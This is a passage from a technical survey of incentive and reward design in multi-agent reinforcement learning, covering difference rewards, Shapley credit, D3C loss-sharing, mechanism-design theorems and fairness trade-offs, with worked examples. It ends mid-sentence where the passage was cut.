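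The guarantees are weaker when the agents' decision problems are less restricted. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies a leader who offers extra rewards to several followers, each solving its own Markov decision problem. The leader's score is the value of the followers' joint behaviour minus the cost of the rewards. The algorithm provably reaches a stationary point, where small changes to the rewards bring no improvement, but a very different set of rewards might be much better. The leader has to know the followers' problems, and followers with several equally good policies must choose the one the leader prefers. If they might not, the leader can add a small bonus for that policy, as the mediator does with $\alpha$ when it steers no-regret learners.

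## How is a global objective passed to the agents, and which objectives can be reached?

A mediator that pays agents from outside has to take their own rewards as given, but a designer who trains the agents can also choose the rewards they are trained on. To turn a score for the group into a training reward for each agent, designers commonly give every agent the whole score, give each agent the difference it makes to the score, or mix the rewards the agents already have.

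The table applies all three to the prisoner's dilemma, with total reward as the global objective. The difference reward is the total minus what the total would have been if the agent had defected. The mixture is half the agent's own reward plus half the other agent's.

| The other agent | This agent | Own reward | Whole score | Difference reward | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
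| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that trains on its own reward still defects. An agent that trains on any of the other three signals does better by cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

An objective is reachable if the permitted changes to the agents' incentives can make its optimum an equilibrium. If every agent may receive the whole score as its reward, every objective is reachable, whether it is total welfare, minimum welfare, a goal state or a target behaviour. The joint policy with the highest score is then an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the score by changing its own policy. It is less certain that the agents will learn to reach it.

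### One score for everyone

The main drawback of a shared score is noise. In *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues point out that every agent receives the same signal whether or not its own actions helped, which makes credit assignment difficult.

Suppose 100 agents each add 0 or 1 to the score at random while they explore. One agent's choice changes the score by 1, but the choices of the other 99 make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. To estimate its own effect with a standard error of 0.5, the agent would need about 200 trials of each action. With 10,000 agents, it would need about 20,000.

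A shared score can also have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two agents each receive 8 if both choose the first of two actions, 0 if both choose the second, and −12 if their choices differ. Both choosing the second is an equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone would reduce the score from 0 to −12. The best outcome is reachable, but once both agents have settled on the second action, neither has a reason to switch alone.

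### The difference an agent makes

The difference reward removes most of the noise. Let $G$ be the global objective, $a_i$ agent $i$'s action and $a_{-i}$ the actions of the others. The designer fixes a default action $c_i$, which may mean doing nothing or being absent, and gives the agent

$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

If the default in the example with 100 agents is to add 0, the contributions of the other 99 cancel, and the agent receives exactly 1 or 0. It can then tell which action is better by trying each one once.

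Garrido-Merchán proves that difference rewards lead to the same pure Nash equilibria as the shared score. The second term doesn't depend on $a_i$, so when the agent compares two actions, that term drops out:

$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

Every objective therefore stays reachable, but the inferior equilibria also remain. In the game with payoffs of 8, 0 and −12, difference rewards give agents no more reason to stop choosing the second action than the shared score does. They also give agents little guidance when a task raises the score only if several agents act together, because removing one agent from a group that is still too small doesn't change the score. A method called D++ addresses this by measuring how the score would change if copies of the agent were added.

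Difference rewards usually don't add up to the score. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents produce 14 together. They would produce 8 without the first, 8 without the second and 11 without the third. Their difference rewards are therefore 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15 because each agent gets full credit for gains that depend on several of them. The sum can also be too low. If two agents put out a fire that either could have put out alone, each has a difference reward of zero.

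The Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, does divide the score exactly. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every order in which the agents could join the group. In the example, the third agent adds 1 if it joins first, 4 if second and 3 if last, so its Shapley value is 8/3. The other two get 17/3 each, and the three values add up to 14. Computing the values exactly requires the score of every possible subgroup, and with 20 agents there are about a million.

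### Credit in a simulated wildfire

To compute a difference reward, a designer needs to know what would have happened without the agent's action. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) uses a simulator in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random across a grid. The simulator can return to any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and replay the next step without one agent's water drop or firebreak. That agent's difference reward is the extra burning that results.

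Moghaddasi trained teams with the same learning algorithm and changed only the reward. The score was how long each cell burned, up to a cap, averaged over the map, so lower was better. Teams scored 26.6% when trained on the shared reward and 20.9% when trained on difference rewards. Difference rewards led to better scores in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. They also did better in all eight comparisons with a simpler individual reward, which counted the cells that an agent treated on or next to the fire. To get this improvement, an agent's individual reward therefore had to measure its effect on the group's score.

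The replay covers only one step, so Garrido-Merchán's proof does not strictly apply to whole episodes. An agent's earlier actions still affect the fire in the replay that leaves the agent out, so the subtracted term depends on what the agent does.

Most environments can't be rewound, so researchers often train a network, called a critic, to estimate the counterfactual. COMA, a well-known method from 2018, uses a critic to predict the team's return for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is the prediction for the action it chose minus the average prediction across all its possible actions, weighted by how likely its current policy is to choose each one. In the wildfire, this kind of credit did no better than the shared reward.

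Moghaddasi then compared four trained critics with the results of replaying each action to the end of the episode. The critics explained about 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, and they ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Random events affected the return far more than any one action did, so a critic could predict returns accurately and still be wrong about the small differences that matter for credit. A designer who uses learned credit should therefore check it against at least a few replayed cases.

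In teams of language models, it is also hard to measure an agent's contribution by removing it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards a model with the joint result minus the result without its contribution, and requires that the second result not depend on what the removed model wrote. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tests a similar reward for agents that each describe one region of a medical image, while another agent combines their texts into a report. Removing a text gives the combining agent an input unlike those it normally sees, so the change in the score partly reflects how well that agent copes with the gap, as well as what the missing text was worth.

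### Do the training rewards have to add up?

Budget balance means that sharing or payments don't change the total reward. If 100 agents each receive the whole score, their rewards add up to 100 times the score, and difference rewards can add up to more or less than the score. This doesn't matter if the rewards are only numbers in a training program, since nobody has to pay them. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) calls the constraint unwarranted when a designer writes the agents' objectives, and shows that dropping it can improve the guaranteed quality of equilibria. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) adds that one standard method of analysis favours rewards that add up to the full score, although rewards that add up to less can have better guarantees than that method suggests.

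The constraint matters when the rewards are money and the agents bear costs the designer can't see. In *Compensation Design* (2026), payments have to stay within a budget for every possible group of participants and can't depend on their private costs. Dividing the proceeds by Shapley value may then leave the game with no pure Nash equilibrium.

A small example shows how budget balance and hidden costs interact. Two workers choose efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$, produce $e_1 + e_2$, and each bear a cost of $e_i^2/2$. Output minus total cost is highest when each chooses an effort of 1. If they split the output equally, each gains only half of what an extra unit of effort produces and so chooses an effort of 1/2. Bengt Holmström proved that, in teams of this kind, no way of dividing the whole output makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium.

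Learning agents can avoid this problem if the designer can read their costs. Each agent can then train on half of the group's output minus half of the two agents' combined costs. The training rewards still add up to the original total, and each agent now does best with an effort of 1.

### Mixing the rewards agents already have

The third approach, reward sharing, starts from agents that already have sensible rewards of their own. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma trains on a share $s$ of its own reward plus a share $1-s$ of the other's. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 for cooperating and $5s$ for defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when $s$ is at most 0.6. Against a defector, it gets $5(1-s)$ for cooperating and 1 for defecting. When $s$ is between 0.6 and 0.8, one agent cooperates and the other defects in the only pure equilibria, and above 0.8 both defect.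 Sharing needs no outside payment, whereas an outside party would have to pay 4 points to bring about mutual cooperation.

With many agents and complicated environments, nobody can work out the right shares by hand. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, developed an early method for learning them during training. Their aim was to lower the price of anarchy, which for losses is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible total loss}}.$$

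In the road network with the shortcut, every driver takes 80 minutes at equilibrium but could take 65, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. A value of 1 would mean that even the worst equilibrium is as good as central planning. For road networks with very many drivers and delays that rise linearly with traffic, the ratio never exceeds 4/3. Garrido-Merchán notes that this limit also applies to the average result of no-regret learners. He suggests computing the price of anarchy before blaming the learning algorithm, because a gap of that size can come from the incentives alone.

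### How D3C adjusts the mixture

The name stands for "decentralised, differentiable, dynamic compromise". The method has five parts.

1. **The sharing matrix.** Let $f_i$ be agent $i$'s original loss. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s loss that goes into agent $j$'s training loss, so agent $i$ trains on $f_i^A = \sum_j A_{ji} f_j$. Each agent controls its own row of the matrix, which says how it divides its loss among the group. The shares are never negative and each row adds up to 1, which ensures budget balance. At the start, each agent keeps 99% of its own loss.

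2. **A local price of anarchy.** Computing $\rho$ requires finding the worst equilibrium and the best joint strategy, which is usually intractable. Gemp and colleagues consider only the short line between the agents' current strategies and the strategies they will have after the next learning step.

3. **An upper bound.** If the losses are positive and smooth enough and the step size $\Delta t$ is small, the local price of anarchy is at most the largest of the agents' individual values

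$$\rho_i = 1 + \Delta t \,\max\left(0,\; \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i^A + \frac{\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_i^A \rVert^2}{\bar\mu f_i^A}\right),$$

up to an error of order $\Delta t^2$. Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s strategy and $\bar\mu$ is a constant that the designer sets. The first term is the rate at which the agent's loss is changing, and the second depends on how fast its own learning should be reducing that loss. With $\bar\mu = 1$, what remains is the harm that the other agents' learning is doing to it.

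4. **The rule for changing shares.** In practice the researchers replace the bracket with $\max(0, \frac{d}{dt} f_i^A + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. As long as an agent's loss falls faster than $\epsilon$, this is zero and the agent keeps its mixture. Otherwise it changes the mixture in the direction that lowers the bound. The rule resembles "win-stay, lose-shift", a successful strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Reinforcement learners can't calculate that direction, so they make a small random change to their shares and keep it for a random number of training steps. If the agent's average return has dropped by the end of the trial, it moves its shares the opposite way.

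5. **A penalty for departing from selfish weights.** Each agent can also minimise $-\nu \log A_{ii}$, where $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. This costs almost nothing when an agent keeps 99% of its own loss, $0.69\nu$ when it keeps half, and grows without limit as its share approaches zero.

One of the tests of D3C used Coins, a game in which two agents collect coins of two types. Any coin gives its collector 1 point, but when an agent takes a coin of the other agent's type, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents using D3C came close to the total return of agents trained directly on the total. During training, they sometimes learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins, and then learned to cooperate again. They put more weight on their own rewards while they were taking each other's coins. D3C adjusts the mixture of rewards according to whether results are improving,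 so it doesn't guarantee that a good mixture will last.

Budget balance is the only property the researchers wanted that holds exactly. Their bounds cover only two global objectives, the total loss and the largest individual loss. Kwon and colleagues put other objectives into the same program. This works computationally, but it does not establish whether any mixture can reach the optimum.

### Which targets can mixing reach?

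Kwon and colleagues answer that question for a continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and their losses are

$$\ell_1 = x_1^2 + (x_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \ell_2 = x_2^2 + (x_1 - 1)^2.$$

Each player prefers to choose 0 while the other chooses 1. Without sharing, both choose 0 and each has a loss of 1. If both chose 1/2, each would have a loss of 1/2, so the price of anarchy is 2. The global objective is the squared distance from a target pair of choices, and the designer can change only the sharing matrix.

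With sharing, player 1 minimises $A_{11}\ell_1 + A_{21}\ell_2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $x_1$ to zero gives

$$2A_{11}x_1 + 2A_{21}(x_1 - 1) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_1 = \frac{A_{21}}{A_{11} + A_{21}}.$$

The same calculation for player 2 gives

$$x_2 = \frac{A_{12}}{A_{12} + A_{22}}.$$

Player 1's choice therefore depends only on how its weight on player 2's loss compares with its weight on its own.

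Under budget balance, $A_{12} = 1 - A_{11}$ and $A_{21} = 1 - A_{22}$, so $x_1$ is below 1/2 exactly when $1 - A_{22} < A_{11}$, and $x_2$ is below 1/2 exactly when $1 - A_{11} < A_{22}$. Both conditions are equivalent to $A_{11} + A_{22} > 1$. If the sum is less than 1, both choices are above 1/2, and if it equals 1, both are exactly 1/2. These results exclude the case in which one player trains on nothing. Solving the equations for the sharing matrix shows that some matrix reaches every target with both choices below 1/2 or both above.

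| Target | $A_{11}$ | $A_{12}$ | $A_{21}$ | $A_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Reaching the last target requires breaking budget balance. Player 1 chooses 0.2 only if it gives player 2's loss a quarter of the weight it gives its own, and player 2 chooses 0.8 only if it gives player 1's loss four times the weight it gives its own. Both players then give player 1's loss four times the weight of player 2's, so the second row of the matrix can sum to at most a quarter of the first. At least three-quarters of player 2's loss must therefore be left out of training.

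Kwon and colleagues call this "money burning" and prove that it makes every target in the game reachable. Each player's choice depends only on the ratio of its two weights, so the designer can pick any ratios and then scale the weights down until no row exceeds 1.

The target (0.2, 0.8) is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other pair of choices lowers one player's loss without raising the other's. All Pareto-efficient pairs have $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and each minimises some weighted sum of the two losses. Budget-balanced mixing can reach only one of them, (0.5, 0.5), which minimises the unweighted total. A designer with a reason to favour one player therefore can't do so efficiently with budget-balanced mixing in this game.

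The researchers ran D3C three times on each target in a grid, and the results matched the theory. The players reached the reachable targets and often ended up fairly close to the unreachable ones. The remaining error grew with the target's distance from the reachable region. For example, no budget-balanced mixture can bring the players closer than 0.3 to the target (0.2, 0.8).

### Opposed and identical interests

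Mixing works poorly when the agents' interests are completely opposed. Kwon and colleagues use a game with losses $\ell_1 = x_1x_2$ and $\ell_2 = -x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ can take any value and the only equilibrium is at (0, 0). Under budget balance, player 1 trains on $k x_1 x_2$ and player 2 on $-k x_1 x_2$, where $k = A_{11} - A_{21}$, so the mixed game is still zero-sum. If both players reduce their losses by gradient descent, $x_1$ moves in proportion to $-k x_2$ and $x_2$ in proportion to $k x_1$. This movement is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so the players circle around it.

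With learning steps of finite size, the players drift away from the equilibrium. In Garrido-Merchán's equivalent game, two players without sharing start at (0.5, 0.5), about 0.71 from the equilibrium, and are 0.91 away after 50 steps of size 0.1. No budget-balanced matrix can bring them closer, even if it changes during training. If the designer may discard losses, a matrix that changes with the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can bring them closer. A fixed matrix still fails, because weights that pull the players inwards when the signs match push them outwards when the signs differ.

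The target in this game is an equilibrium, so the failure comes from the learning dynamics, and a different learning rule can fix it without any sharing. In Garrido-Merchán's example, if one player anticipates the other's next step, the distance falls to 0.50 over the same 50 steps.

If all agents have the same loss, mixing their losses has no useful effect, because any weighted sum of identical losses is a multiple of that loss. This changes the speed of learning but not what is best for the agents. A team of robots that all train on delivery time can't learn to save energy by exchanging delivery scores, so the designer has to add a signal for energy use.

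### When the designer has to ask the agents

So far we have assumed that the designer can see every agent's reward. If the agents act for people or companies with private preferences, the designer has to rely on what those people or companies report, and they may lie. Economists have studied which objectives can still be reached in that case.

When the global objective is the sum of the agents' values, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism sets payments so that each agent does best by reporting its values honestly. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one bidder values item A at 6, another values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 and either item alone at nothing. The best allocation gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 11. Without the first bidder, the others could have had a total value of 9, but they now get 5, so the first bidder pays 4. By the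 same reasoning, the second pays 3. Each winner gains 2, which equals its difference reward, 11 − 9. The payments aren't budget-balanced, because the bidders pay a total of 7 that none of them receives.

**Roberts's theorem** shows how few other objectives can work this way. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give a full statement. Each agent $i$ privately knows its value $t_i^a$ for each outcome $a$. There are finitely many outcomes and at least three, and the values can be any real numbers. Agents care about their value plus any payment they receive. A deterministic rule chooses an outcome from their reports, and every outcome is the choice for some set of reports. If some system of payments makes honesty best for every agent whatever the others report, the rule must always choose an outcome that maximises

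$$\sum_i \lambda_i t_i^a - \kappa(a),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are not negative and not all zero. The term $\kappa(a)$ depends on the outcome but not on the agents' values. It lets the designer favour a clean river for its own sake, for example, so the theorem doesn't restrict the designer to welfare alone.

It does rule out maximising the minimum. Suppose agent B values outcome $x$ at 3 and outcome $y$ at 10. If agent A values them at 3 and 2, the minimums are 3 and 2, and the rule chooses $x$. If A values them at 14 and 12, the minimums are 3 and 10, and the rule chooses $y$. Let $p_x$ and $p_y$ be what A pays under each outcome. These amounts can depend on A's report only through the outcome, because otherwise A would give whichever report led to the lower payment. For A to be honest in the first case, $3 - p_x$ must be at least $2 - p_y$, so $x$ can cost at most 1 more than $y$.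 In the second case, $12 - p_y$ must be at least $14 - p_x$, so $x$ must cost at least 2 more than $y$, and no payments satisfy both conditions.

Roberts's theorem needs the assumption that values can be any real number. Mishra and Sen give an example where values lie between 0 and 1 and a rule outside Roberts's family still makes honesty best. But they prove that if the rule must treat all outcomes symmetrically, only weighted sums make honesty best, even when each agent's values lie within fixed limits. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem to some agents for whom money doesn't simply add to value, using their willingness to pay in place of their values. That version also requires that taking part never leaves an agent worse off and that the designer never pays the agents.

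### A sale that needs a subsidy

**The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem** shows that even the unweighted sum can be out of reach when budgets must balance and agents can refuse to take part. In Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, a seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer may want. Each knows only its own value for the object. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the intervals overlap. Both traders are neutral about risk. No rule for trading can then meet all four of these conditions:

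- Honest reports are an equilibrium.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.

Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One way to make the traders report honestly is to charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither can influence its own price. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.9, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.9, and an outsider has to supply 0.5. The average subsidy is 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that every efficient rule needs an average subsidy at least this large.

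Without a subsidy, the best rule allows trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. This preserves 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. The theorem depends on values that vary continuously. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 meets all four conditions.

### What follows for agents whose rewards are readable?

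Both theorems are about private information. A designer who can read the agents' rewards doesn't need honest reports, and can still compute the minimum reward and train every agent on it. Kwon and colleagues cite Roberts's theorem as proof that weighted sums are the only objectives a designer can be sure of optimising. That is roughly right for rules that rely on reports, but it doesn't explain the limits of mixing in their own game. Budget-balanced mixing can't reach the target (0.2, 0.8), even though that target minimises a weighted sum of losses, as Roberts's theorem allows. Mixing easily reaches (0.3, 0.3), which doesn't minimise any weighted sum.

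Gemp and colleagues use the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem to explain why D3C aims to meet its design goals only approximately. They take "incentive compatible" to mean that the resulting behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, whereas the theorem concerns honest reports of private values. D3C agents broadcast their rewards at every step, so if the broadcasts are accurate, the theorem doesn't apply directly.

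The theorems matter again when the agents belong to different owners. An owner could alter the rewards that its agent broadcasts, perhaps exaggerating its losses so that the others make more allowance for it. An owner could also withdraw. At (0.2, 0.8), player 2's loss is 1.28, compared with 1 when nobody shares, so its owner would do better to refuse the scheme. A city that coordinates the cars of competing companies has to consider both possibilities, unlike a company that runs every vehicle in a fleet.

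## How does the choice of objective change the trade-off with individual interests?

Owners may refuse a scheme that makes their agents worse off, so a designer should work out how much of their own reward the agents would give up for a global objective, and which would give up the most.

### Drawing the frontier

Kwon and colleagues measure the conflict by looking for the joint strategy $x$ that minimises

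$$g(x) + \lambda\,\bar\ell(x),$$

where $g$ is the global loss, $\bar\ell$ is the average of the agents' own losses, and the weight $\lambda$ expresses how much the agents' own interests count. Each weight gives one point. Plotting $g$ against $\bar\ell$ for many weights traces the trade-off frontier, where any improvement in the global loss makes the average local loss worse.

In their two-player game, each player prefers to choose 0 while the other chooses 1. Suppose the target is (0.3, 0.3) and $g$ is the squared distance from it. The average loss simplifies to

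$$\bar\ell = \tfrac12 + (x_1 - \tfrac12)^2 + (x_2 - \tfrac12)^2,$$

so on average the players are best off at (0.5, 0.5). Setting the derivative of $g + \lambda\bar\ell$ to zero gives

$$x_1 = x_2 = \frac{0.3 + 0.5\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Joint choice | Squared distance from target | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | (0.34, 0.34) | 0.003 | 0.551 |
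| 1 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 3 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.045 | 0.505 |
| Approaching infinity | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The first step away from the target, from the first row to the second, lowers the average loss by nine times as much as it raises the squared distance. Near the other end, lowering the average loss by the last 0.005 raises the squared distance by 0.035. A designer who gives any weight to the players' interests should therefore accept a small distance from the target.

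The length of the frontier depends on the target. With a target of (0.5, 0.5), the frontier is a single point, because that target is also best for the players. With a target of (0, 0), it runs from an average loss of 1 down to 0.5.

Kwon and colleagues compared these frontiers with the results of D3C, the algorithm that learns how agents should mix their losses. Without a penalty for departing from selfish weights, D3C reached points on the frontier. A stronger penalty pushed play towards (0, 0), where players end up if they don't share losses. When the target is (0.3, 0.3), that outcome has a squared distance of 0.18 from it and an average loss of 1, both worse than at the target itself. Keeping agents close to their original objectives therefore didn't protect their interests, because in this game pursuing those objectives harms them.

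### What the average hides

The target (0.3, 0.7) has the same average loss as (0.3, 0.3), but player 1's loss is 0.18 and player 2's is 0.98. Each would have a loss of 1 without sharing, so player 1 gets nearly all the benefit, and a plot of the average loss can't show this. Kwon and colleagues plotted only the average because their four targets treated both players alike. With an asymmetric target, a designer should also plot each agent's loss, or at least the largest one, and compare it with that agent's loss without sharing.

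Average welfare is also uninformative when the global objective is total welfare, because the total is the average multiplied by the number of agents. The frontier is therefore a single point, however badly some agents do.

### Four objectives for four drivers

Braess's paradox affects real roads as well as the small network in which a free shortcut raises every driver's commute from 65 to 80 minutes. Gemp and colleagues cite the 2009 closure of Broadway near Times Square, which New York's mayor ordered to relieve congestion. They also generated 1,000 random networks that exhibit the paradox. In these networks, drivers using D3C had shorter commutes on average than drivers who couldn't share losses.

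City planners usually care about more than speed. When Westminster City Council closed the Strand in London to motorists, it expected to improve both traffic flow and public space. Kwon and colleagues therefore gave D3C four objectives for the network with the shortcut: total commute time, inequality (the sum of the gaps between each driver's commute time and the average), commute time plus inequality, and carbon emissions. The emissions objective assumes one tree on each of the old routes and two on the shortcut, with each tree offsetting the emissions of one car on its route.

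The table works out four ways to divide the drivers, assuming that each sticks to one route.

| Via A, via B, shortcut | Commute times | Average | Inequality | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 75, 75, 65, 50 | 66.25 | 35 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 75, 75, 60, 60 | 67.5 | 30 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0 | 2 |

Over ten training runs per objective, D3C lowered all four. Kwon and colleagues report that inequality and emissions conflicted with the drivers' own interests, and that D3C improved both but left the drivers worse off. The table suggests that the two conflicts differ in kind. Emissions can't reach zero unless the average commute rises to at least 67.5 minutes, so that trade-off is unavoidable. Inequality, however, is zero both when everyone takes 65 minutes and when everyone takes 80. A designer could have perfect equality without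 harming the drivers, but an algorithm that minimises only inequality can't improve its objective by leaving the 80-minute equilibrium.

Achieving zero emissions adds 2.5 minutes to the average journey compared with the best split, with two drivers losing 10 minutes and two gaining 5. All four drivers gain compared with the 80-minute equilibrium that selfish drivers would produce. Whether the emissions objective has losers therefore depends on which of these two baselines the designer uses.

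This example also shows a weakness of drawing the frontier with a weighted sum. Minimising emissions plus $\lambda$ times the average commute selects the zero-emission split when $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and the 65-minute split when it is above 0.8. The compromise in the second row is also on the frontier, but it only ties with the other two, at exactly $\lambda = 0.8$, so a designer who tries a handful of weights could easily miss it.

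The most surprising result was that runs targeting both commute time and inequality ended with shorter commutes than runs targeting commute time alone. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the inequality term acts as a regulariser, an extra term that makes the best solution easier to find. The arithmetic partly supports this. In the first three rows, total commute time is 260, 265 and 270 minutes, so the best split is only slightly better than the others. With inequality added, the scores are 260, 300 and 300.

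The extra term helps less further away. If all four drivers are using the shortcut and one leaves it, the total falls by 25 minutes but inequality rises by 22.5, so the combined score hardly improves. The benefit may therefore depend on where learning starts.

### Welfare and equity in Clean Up

Kwon and colleagues then looked for an objective that would make agents share the work in their seven-agent version of Clean Up. Besides the prosocial agents and the D3C agents with the welfare objective, they trained selfish agents and D3C agents with two other objectives, equity and welfare plus equity. They defined equity as minus the sum of each agent's distance from the average reward. Each condition again had only three training runs.

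| Training | Harvest | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Poor | High |
| Total reward (prosocial) | Good | Low |
| D3C, welfare | Poor | High |
| D3C, equity | Poor | High |
| D3C, welfare plus equity | Good | Clearly higher than prosocial |

A group that harvests little can easily reach high equity, because small rewards can't be far apart. The group given equity alone had a smaller harvest than the group given welfare plus equity, but its small reward gaps made up for this, so the two groups scored similarly on the combined objective.

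The combined objective gives inequality a weight of 1, although with seven agents any weight above 7/12 can violate the Pareto condition. If only one agent is above the average, an extra apple for that agent lowers the score by 5/7 of a point. The good harvest suggests this did no serious harm here, but the formula may not express what a designer wants.

Kwon and colleagues also conclude that D3C with the welfare objective put the global objective ahead of the agents' own rewards. If the local objective is the average reward, this can't be right, because welfare is seven times that average, so the two always rise and fall together. A simpler reading is that the agents in this condition failed to learn. The researchers estimated the best possible values from the highest rewards in their own runs, so the best trade-off they found is only the best among the methods they tried.

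The researchers hoped that the combined objective would lead agents to take turns cleaning, and they suspect that it did, but they didn't report who cleaned when. Similar rewards could also mean that every agent did a little of both jobs all the time. Turn-taking also doesn't require an equity term. In a five-agent version of the game, Gemp and colleagues used D3C with welfare as the only objective, and the agents took turns and all earned some reward. When they instead trained agents directly on the total reward, three agents always picked apples and two always cleaned.

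### Playing with strangers

Kwon and colleagues next tested the agents in Clean Up with bots they had never met. In some scenarios, a trained agent joined a population of altruistic bots, or of bots that took turns and began either by cleaning or by eating. In others, the trained agents were the majority, and the newcomers were free riders or bots that cleaned only if others did. When rewards in each scenario were scaled from 0 to 1, agents trained on welfare plus equity had the highest average.

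They even did better than agents trained in the test scenarios themselves, whose scores were meant to be an upper limit. Those agents probably hadn't finished learning, a possibility the researchers acknowledge, so beating them means little.

Kwon and colleagues offer three explanations for the good results with strangers:

- Turn-taking during training may have prepared the agents for different partners. A weaker version of this idea is plausible even if they never took turns. An agent that can only clean earns nothing among altruists who already clean, and an agent that can only pick apples is no help among free riders. The prosocial groups contained such specialists.
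- The bots may have behaved like the agents' training partners. If so, the advantage should be largest with turn-taking bots and smallest with free riders. The researchers note that the improvement appeared only in some scenarios, but they don't test for this pattern.
- Reward sharing may have produced a more varied group of partners to learn from. But the groups trained on welfare alone and on equity alone also shared rewards, and they did worse, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

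It may matter more that those two groups had harvested poorly even among themselves. A better test would compare groups with equal harvests and check whether agents that had practised both jobs did better with strangers. With three runs per condition, the existing data can't settle this.

### When a fair objective raises the total

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, that a fairness objective can produce a larger harvest than targeting the harvest itself. They trained seven agents in Clean Up on either the total reward or the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected returns, which ranks outcomes in the same way as the product of those returns. Groups trained on the logarithmic objective harvested about 120 apples, divided fairly evenly. Groups trained on total reward harvested about 40, all picked by two agents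 while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini index was close to 0.8.

This doesn't show that maximising the total leads to small harvests, since the prosocial agents in the earlier experiments harvested well. It shows that the total can be harder to learn from, because a shared score is noisy. With logarithms, the training signal is

$$\sum_j \frac{A_j}{V_j},$$

where $V_j$ is agent $j$'s expected return and $A_j$ measures how much better things turned out for $j$ than expected. If A expects 10 apples and B expects 1, an extra apple for B counts ten times as much. Xu and colleagues argue that this weakens the noise from other agents' rewards and encourages the group to explore whenever the division becomes uneven.

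*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a wider family of objectives, in which the weight on agent $j$ is $1/V_j^{\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the sum of the agents' values $V_j$, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the sum of their logarithms. A very large $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst-off agent. The agents choose their improvements one after another, each taking the earlier choices into account.

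Xu and colleagues also varied how much each agent cared about the others. Agent $i$ maximised

$$\log V_i + c\sum_{j \ne i} \log V_j.$$

Agents that gave full weight to the group ($c = 1$) had the smallest harvest and the most inequality. The best value of $c$ was 0.7, and the harvest also dropped when $c$ was only 0.2. Xu and colleagues think some self-interest helps because agents then start picking apples without waiting for others, while too much leaves the river dirty. In this experiment, giving some weight to individual interests therefore served the global objective. The study covers one game with short episodes of 100 steps, and the algorithm used for these tests departs from the theory that justifies the weights.

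The logarithmic objective can also make cooperation possible with less altruism. Take the prisoner's dilemma with one point added to every reward, so that mutual cooperation gives 4 each and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 1. If agents add $c$ times the other's reward to their own, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when $4 + 4c \ge 6 + c$, so $c$ must be at least 0.67. With logarithms, the condition is

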